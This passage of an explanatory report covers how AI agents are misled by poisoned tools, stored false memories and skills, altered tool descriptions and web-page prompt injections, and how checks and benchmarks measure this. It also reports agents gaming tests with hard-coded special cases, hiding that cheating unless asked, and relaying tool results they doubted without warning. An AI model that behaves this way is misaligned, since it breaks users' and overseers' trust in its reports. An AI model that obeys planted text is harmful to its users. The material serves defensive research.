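Because the tables were small and artificial, these results are also weak evidence of how often such errors happen in ordinary work. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, average success fell more with GPT-5.4-mini (from 99% to 49%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 99% to 78%).

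An agent may even suspect an error and not report it. In experiments with web search, code execution and delegation to other models, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents often accepted wrong tool results when they could have answered correctly without tools. Sometimes they questioned a result in their reasoning and then gave it to the user without a warning. Prompting agents to verify results reduced the problem.

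A few wrong values can affect many tasks. *ProbeID* (2026) tested the effects of replacing trusted tools with altered ones. The altered tools returned wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls, but these affected 15 of 16 tasks, since each task involved dozens of calls. A measure of whether the tasks appeared complete did not detect the wrong values. The proposed defense sends test questions to a tool and compares its answers with those of the original. With this check, 20 of 1,159 calls returned wrong values, affecting 9 tasks, and the system refused another 102 calls. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test questions did not cover the changed behavior.

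### False information kept for later

An agent can also store false information and use it in a later task. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a sleeper attack. The agent reads hostile text during one request and keeps something from it. The harm comes when the user makes another request, which may look unrelated.

They tested seven models with simulated tools and three places where an agent can keep information: the history of the current conversation, a memory of saved notes, and skills, which here are reusable instructions that the agent can update itself. The table shows how often false information led to the attacker's result:

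| Where the false information was | Average success |
|---|---|
| Read and used within one request | 14.1% |
| Conversation history | 68.9% |
| Skills | 58.8% |
| Memory | 40.7% |

The three kinds of storage average 56.1%. Li and colleagues give an overall mean of 45.6%, which includes the attacks within one request.

In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent asked for confirmation if it read the attacker's false product number during that request, but if the number was already in its history, it deleted the product the attacker had chosen. A policy that checked only which tool the agent used would allow this, because the user did want a deletion. A defence that inspects only what the agent reads during the current request would also miss the attack, because the hostile text arrived earlier.

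False information can keep affecting an agent for a long time. In a test of up to 20 interactions, the attack success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false information was in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. Starting a new session clears the history but may leave false information in skills or memory. Li and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved false information to memory and tested whether the attacks that had failed would succeed in a new session. Counting both sessions, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 60.7% to 94.3%.

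The success rates depend on which tasks the researchers included, since they left out those that the agent could not carry out even when the user asked directly. Attacks using stored false information also worked outside simulated tools. In OpenCode, a real coding agent working in an isolated environment, they succeeded in 60% of 50 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 74% of 50 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2.

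A monitor that checked both incoming text and attempts to save it was the best of three defences on average. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.8% to 16.4% across four models, including attacks that stored instructions as well as those that stored false information. The reduction is useful, but the monitor has to detect that a product number is false, and often nothing in the text shows this.

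A wrong value from memory does not prove an attack. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's own stored preferences can distort tool calls where they do not apply. A note that the user likes to save money may lead the agent to economize on something important. Such memories produced degraded values at rates of 38% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Checking the value before acting on it helps whether or not an attacker caused the error.

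### A correct lookup and a wrong bill

An agent can also misreport data that it has retrieved correctly, as happened in a test of RATION, a policy system designed to limit risks that build up during a run (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026). *RATION* also describes an injection that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. A policy may allow each restart, but together they keep the service unavailable.

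RATION therefore combines two kinds of rule. A language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. Records of similar tasks provide a list of tools and the usual number of calls and tokens. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that breaks a limit from the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a run exceeds the usual amount of activity, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by half. RATION reduced attack success from 62.5% to effectively zero on AgentDojo, and from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap, a larger and harder suite. It barely changed the share of ordinary tasks completed on either suite.

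In one DTap task, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The agent called the right tool with the right customer number and received the correct amount, $75.89, but told the user the bill was $80.00. An attacker had changed the billing tool's description, and the agent followed a false rule in it. RATION had no reason to block the lookup, and it does not check the text of the final answer.

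Du and colleagues had assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy, so RATION was not meant to stop this attack. They repaired this by restoring each description from a trusted copy before the agent received it. In the telecom part of DTap, two attack methods that adapted to RATION had succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases. After the repair, both succeeded in 1.2%, even though the researchers let the attacks adapt again. This is good evidence that the altered descriptions caused the earlier successes.

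The repair works because the developer has a trusted copy of the description. There may be no trusted copy of a web page or an interviewer's file. The repair removes only one source of false rules, and it doesn't check the answer. Here, a short program could check the answer by requiring the amount in the reply to match the amount from the lookup.

*DICE* (2026), a pilot study, found a similar weakness in applications that consult a trusted service for a judgment. The application could make the wrong final decision even when the service's answers were authentic and correct for the questions it received. Checks that tied each fact to its source, and each answer to the current request and intended action, prevented the wrong decisions in the cases tested. The study used only a few constructed cases, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

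### Whether checking again helps

The obvious remedy is to have the agent check its work. Tao and Yin compared three ways of doing this on the 118 ToxicBench tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In this comparison, the program altered only one tool result per task.

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| A second attempt, without showing the agent its first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
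| A second run that verifies the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist covers things like units, filters and which label each value belongs to. Surprisingly, doing the task again worked best, probably because every tool call after the one alteration could return correct data. The second attempt could then get the right answer without anyone telling the agent to look for an error.

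Explicit verification may have done worse because the agent could see its first answer and stuck too closely to it. But the automatic scoring probably exaggerated the difference. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave explicit verification 80%, while human markers gave both it and a second attempt 100%. The table is therefore weak evidence against asking an agent to verify its work, and better evidence that a check needs access to correct data.

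In another experiment, each relevant tool result had a 25% to 100% chance of being altered, including results the agent obtained while checking. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a real check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every check had returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could identify a result that matched the correct answer in only one of them. So the agents had mostly checked false data against more false data, rather than ignored good evidence.

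A smaller experiment isolated the effect using 24 tasks on three public datasets. The agent rechecked each task twice by starting again and twice by reviewing its earlier work. When it received correct data on its second look, it got 48 of 48 answers right by starting again and 47 of 48 by reviewing. When every occurrence of the needed value was false, it got 0 of 48 right with either method.

### What makes a check independent

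These results suggest a simple way to think about checks. Let w be the chance that the agent's result is wrong and m the chance that the check accepts a wrong result. The chance that an error gets through is w × m. Now let s be the chance that whatever misled the agent also misleads the check, and suppose that the check always fails when this happens. Otherwise, it misses an error with probability m₀. Then

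m = s + (1 − s)m₀.

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a check that shares nothing with the original work misses 5% of the agent's errors. Then 0.5% of results are wrong and pass the check. If half of the agent's errors instead come from false data that also misleads the check, the figure rises to 5.25%. A checker that caught every other error would reduce this only to 5%. When a check shares much with the original work, reducing what they share helps more than improving the checker.

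#### Another source

Tao and Yin point out that a new calculation can still depend on the same table as the first. None of their 133 original tasks included a separate source, so a check could catch an altered tool result but not an error in the table itself. In the interview task, reopening the feedback file would reveal a copying mistake, but detecting that someone had altered the file would require a separate source, such as the interviewer's original email.

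When two sources disagree, the harness needs a rule for choosing between them. *PIPES* (2026) proposes that information from a less trusted source should never contradict or override information from a more trusted one. Under this rule, a customer's comment on a shop's page could not change the shop's price. Somebody still has to rank the sources sensibly. Consulting two pages also helps little if one was copied from the other.

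#### Deterministic recomputation

Ordinary code can recalculate a total or look up a value without reading any of the text that might have misled the agent. Tao and Yin used fixed scripts to confirm that the right answers to their tasks could be recovered. In 119 tasks, the altered result would change the conclusion. A script that went back to the raw data recovered the right answer in all 119 when the program altered one result, and in 110 when it altered every matching result. The other nine required joining several tables, and their raw data was altered before it reached the script.

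Such checks took about 22 to 25 milliseconds each in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) and needed no second model. They can confirm that each step follows correctly, but not that a solution starts from valid premises or addresses the right problem. If the feedback file contains a false score, for example, the code will calculate the average correctly but the result will still be wrong.

Checking code also requires a specification of what counts as correct. If a language model writes that specification, a second specification may contain the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether writing the two in different formal languages would make this less likely. When both specifications were wrong, using different languages reduced how often they had the same wrong meaning from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from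 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

#### A different model

It is easy to add a second model to check the work, and it is better to use a different model from the one that did it. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even though the checker had a fresh context and wasn't told which model had produced each answer.

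A more capable agent's mistakes can also be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that produced answers with 15 that judged them. The judges accepted wrong answers from stronger models more often because those answers tended to be coherent, whereas weaker models often contradicted themselves in ways the judges could notice. Even a polished summary therefore needs checking. If a different model does the check, the same hostile text could still mislead both.

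#### Tests the agent can't edit

For code, the best check is often a set of tests, but a coding agent may have permission to change those too. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured cheating by giving agents tasks in which no honest solution could pass the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their ordinary performance, though they could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

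A developer can let the agent read some tests and hide others. In *Truthgate* (2026), a program outside the agent's environment waits until the agent has stopped, copies its work and runs both sets of tests on the copy, so the agent can no longer change the work or the tests. In experiments on three Claude 5.5 models, every unprompted cheat was a special case written into the solution. The agents almost never disclosed the cheating on their own, but they always did when asked. Asking is therefore worthwhile, although an attacker who controlled the agent could make it lie.

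Cheating seems much rarer when the task is possible. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of ordinary coding work by four agents. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, as expected, because the task asked for new tests. The code never passed an agent's version of the tests while failing the originals. None of these three studies involved an attacker. The case for keeping the tests out of the agent's reach is stronger under attack, because somebody may be trying to produce bad code that passes.

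Hidden tests still cover only what their writer thought of. An agent can deliver a program that passes them all but has a security flaw the tests don't cover.

### Where no reference answer exists

Nobody can write an exact test for whether a candidate would be good at the job, whether a paper is important or whether a summary gives a fair impression, so a person has to judge. Software can still check the parts that have definite answers, and it should probably check first for omissions.

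*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models found faults in chains of reasoning. Both had the most trouble with missing steps. Models detected 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice. In the interview task, a program can confirm that the summary mentions every candidate and every interviewer, so the person can concentrate on whether it represents their views fairly.

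Linking each verdict in the summary to the passage behind it would also help the reviewer find the evidence quickly. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the feedback retracts it. For an important decision, the reviewer should read the original feedback and form an opinion before looking at the agent's verdict, which might otherwise influence their opinion.

This takes time, and checking only a sample can easily miss the error when an attacker has chosen one target. If a summary covers 40 candidates and one verdict is false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect a particular candidate, even though it works well for estimating how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes.

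Asking the interviewers to check can take less work, because each has to read only the lines about their own candidates. A judgment of a paper can't be checked this way, because nobody already knows the answer. The best available check is to have a second qualified person read the paper independently, and the two judgments may reasonably differ.

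## What has been seen in use, and what security tests cover

Researchers wrote nearly all the hostile text in the experiments described so far. Other people plant such text too, but much less is known about how often it harms anyone.

### Injections on the public web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then sorted and inspected the matches to remove tutorials and articles that only discuss them. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

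The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl figure indicates how common injections are, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for injections.

Even that figure is a minimum, because the search could miss injections that use unfamiliar wording or other languages, or that appear in images or on pages behind a login. It would also miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents.

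The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
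| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the disruptive injections (8,469) were meant to make the model produce useless output, such as random text, endless repetition or enough text to exhaust its capacity. The study has no separate total for attempts to waste resources, but one stock request for endless repetition appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Only 157 injections contained text resembling a destructive command, such as one to delete a database.

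Promotion is the category closest to a false but plausible result, because it includes demands for undeserved praise. The garbage category also covers wrong output, but a user would usually notice it.

### Attempts and successes

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these injections by having 13 models summarize pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8.0%, when small models received plain text, which lacks the markup that can show a passage is hidden. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, followed an injection in 5 of 800 runs.

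A further 654 runs, about eight times as many as the injections hijacked, ended in errors that the researchers attribute to pages too long for the model. Without a comparison on clean pages, a tester could easily mistake such errors for the effects of an attack.

The reverse mistake is also possible. The researchers recorded whether a model followed the injection and whether it pointed the injection out, which models did in 838 runs. A model that pointed it out and then declined to summarize the page would still count as having resisted.

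These figures suggest that an agent browsing at random is unlikely to come to harm. If it opened 1,000 pages a day, it would come across about three with an injection each year. At a success rate of 1.6%, it would follow one roughly every 20 years. But agents do not browse at random, and injections were relatively common on some popular job and shopping sites. An attacker who knows what a particular agent will read can also target that agent, though few of the injections in the collection seem to have been written that way.

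The tests used models without tools, so they don't show whether an agent would act on these injections. Of the deletion incidents described earlier, only the one at Amazon involved an attacker, and the attacker's code never ran. There is good evidence that people attempt disruption, but very little that they have succeeded against agents in ordinary use.

Injection attempts may be increasing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google did not estimate what share of pages contained them, and an increase in attempts does not necessarily mean that more succeed. Many injections also stay in place for a long time. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

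### Who plants them, and why

Most injections in the Common Crawl sample (81%) came from the site's operator. Another 18% were in material that other people publish on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. The researchers inferred motives from the wording and did not interview anyone.

Many site owners seem to object to companies collecting their text for AI training. Disruptive injections appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts, and injections meant to protect data or copyright appeared on 1,795. At least 1,617 hosts therefore had both, so much of the disruption is probably meant to deter collection. In one of the published examples, a musician asks AI systems to leave a song out of their training and stream it billions of times instead.

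If an agent visits the page for a legitimate reason and returns random numbers, its user has lost the work, whatever the owner's motive.

Employers and forum operators instead want to detect automated users. Some job advertisements contain an instruction for any AI writing an application to include a phrase that reveals it. An agent that complies still delivers the application the user wanted, through permitted actions, but the phrase could keep the user from getting the job.

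Other people use injections to gain an advantage. The collection includes 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that promote a job candidate. One of the 48 asked the model to lower every other candidate's score, which is the closest the published examples come to sabotaging a rival. The study does not document any business attacking a competitor's agent.

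There is also little direct evidence about vandals. Some injections read like jokes, and the hacker who targeted Amazon's assistant claimed to be giving a warning. A person who enjoys breaking things could write the same text as a site owner who wants to keep scrapers away, so readers can't infer the motive from the wording alone.

### What security tests count

The b3 benchmark, described in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), includes denial of service as one of six categories of attackers' goals. The category covers infinite loops and other excessive use of resources, ending a task too early, malformed output, blocking normal operation and hijacking the content of replies.

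The benchmark tests much less than this list suggests. Only one of its ten scenarios concerns denial of service, and it tests only the hijacking of content. The attacker adds an entry to a chatbot's long-term memory to make it talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh. The score depends on how closely the reply matches that subject, with a deduction for short replies. A chatbot that broke off or replied with random text would score close to zero, like one that had resisted the attack.

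Each b3 test also covers only a single model call, so it cannot measure how long a loop would last or what it would cost. This design makes models easier to compare because whole agents don't have to be simulated. Bazinska and colleagues collected 194,331 attacks through an online game, chose 210 strong ones, and ran them on 34 models.

The paper gives scores for the denial-of-service scenario only in a chart, without exact figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score, but the paper reports that models' relative performance varied considerably between types of task, so the overall ranking is not a reliable guide for a developer worried about availability. All 34 models tested are now old.

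Bazinska and colleagues left out delay and performance on ordinary tasks because other benchmarks measure those. AgentDojo counts completed user tasks, but by their comparison it covers only three of their six categories of goal, and InjecAgent, another test of injections against agents, covers two.

The research literature has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers and found no defence that protected availability. Of the 37 attack papers, 30 mainly targeted integrity and only two targeted availability, both by interfering with a model's reasoning. The survey's search ended before Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their spending limits in 2026.

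All 41 defences in the survey aimed to protect integrity, but this mostly meant preventing actions the user had not asked for. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues recorded time and token use as well as attack success and completed tasks. Some defences raised resource use to as much as three times the normal level. An operator who looks only at the total bill could therefore confuse the added expense of a defence with the effect of an attack.

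### How the OWASP lists classify these harms

OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes lists of major risks, which many companies use to plan their defences. OWASP (2026) released a new list for language-model applications in August, based on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first, excessive agency third, unbounded consumption sixth and misinformation seventh.

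Unbounded consumption is the category for runaway cost. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition, defined it as an application letting users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, and listed denial of service, financial loss and model theft among the consequences. That definition fits a customer who floods a service with requests better than an outsider whose text makes someone else's agent overspend.

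The new edition of the OWASP list seems to give cost more attention. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's summary, reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place. The entry now emphasizes attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker, and the resources that reasoning models can use up.

In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, with an entry on tool misuse that comes closer to attacks within permissions. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues explain in *OWASP ASI02* that the entry covers agents that use authorized tools in harmful ways, such as deleting valuable data. OWASP calls it "loop amplification" when an agent keeps repeating tool calls. Bhavsar and colleagues give the example of a Taco Bell ordering agent that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session, with no hacking involved.

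The categories divide risks partly by cause and partly by result, so one attack can belong to several. If injected instructions make an agent reread files until its budget runs out, the cause is prompt injection, the method is tool misuse and the result is unbounded consumption. A company that assigns each category to a different team could leave nobody responsible for checking whether the agent finished the user's work.

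### Four measurements for a deployer

A deployer needs at least four measurements, each taken on the same tasks with and without hostile text:

| Measurement | What to record | Harm it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Whether the required result exists by the deadline | Early stopping, refusal and endless loops |
| Cost per task | All charges for models and tools, including failed runs | Overspending |
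| Files changed | Every file created, altered or deleted, compared with the changes the task required | Lost or damaged files |
| Correctness | The result compared with a reference answer | Work that is finished but wrong |

No single measurement in the table is enough. An agent that stops immediately costs little to run and damages no files, so only the first measurement would reveal the problem. An agent that reports a false "strong hire" can pass the first three.

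Averages can hide rare but expensive failures. If 99 runs cost 2 cents each and one costs 3 dollars, the average is about 5 cents, so the deployer should also look at the most expensive runs. Counting changed files can also miss damage, because the damage may be in the one file the task was supposed to change. Comparing the file's contents before and after would show it.

The test must have enough runs to detect uncommon failures. If runs are independent and an attack succeeds at the web study's overall rate of 1.6%, a test of 100 runs would record no successful attacks about 20% of the time. With 200 runs, this falls to about 4%. A real attacker may choose more effective text than the tester did, so even a large test with no successful attacks does not prove that an agent is safe.

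Reference answers are the hardest part to supply. For the interview task, the deployer could write feedback files for invented candidates and decide the correct verdicts beforehand. The hostile versions should include near-target injections, like those in NTBench, as well as attempts to stop the work or waste money. Otherwise the test might never cause the harms that the measurements are meant to detect.

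Once the agent is in use, software can record completion, cost and file changes for every run, but real tasks rarely come with a known answer. To check whether the agent still gets answers right, the deployer can occasionally mix in some of the invented cases, keeping their files separate from real candidates' records.
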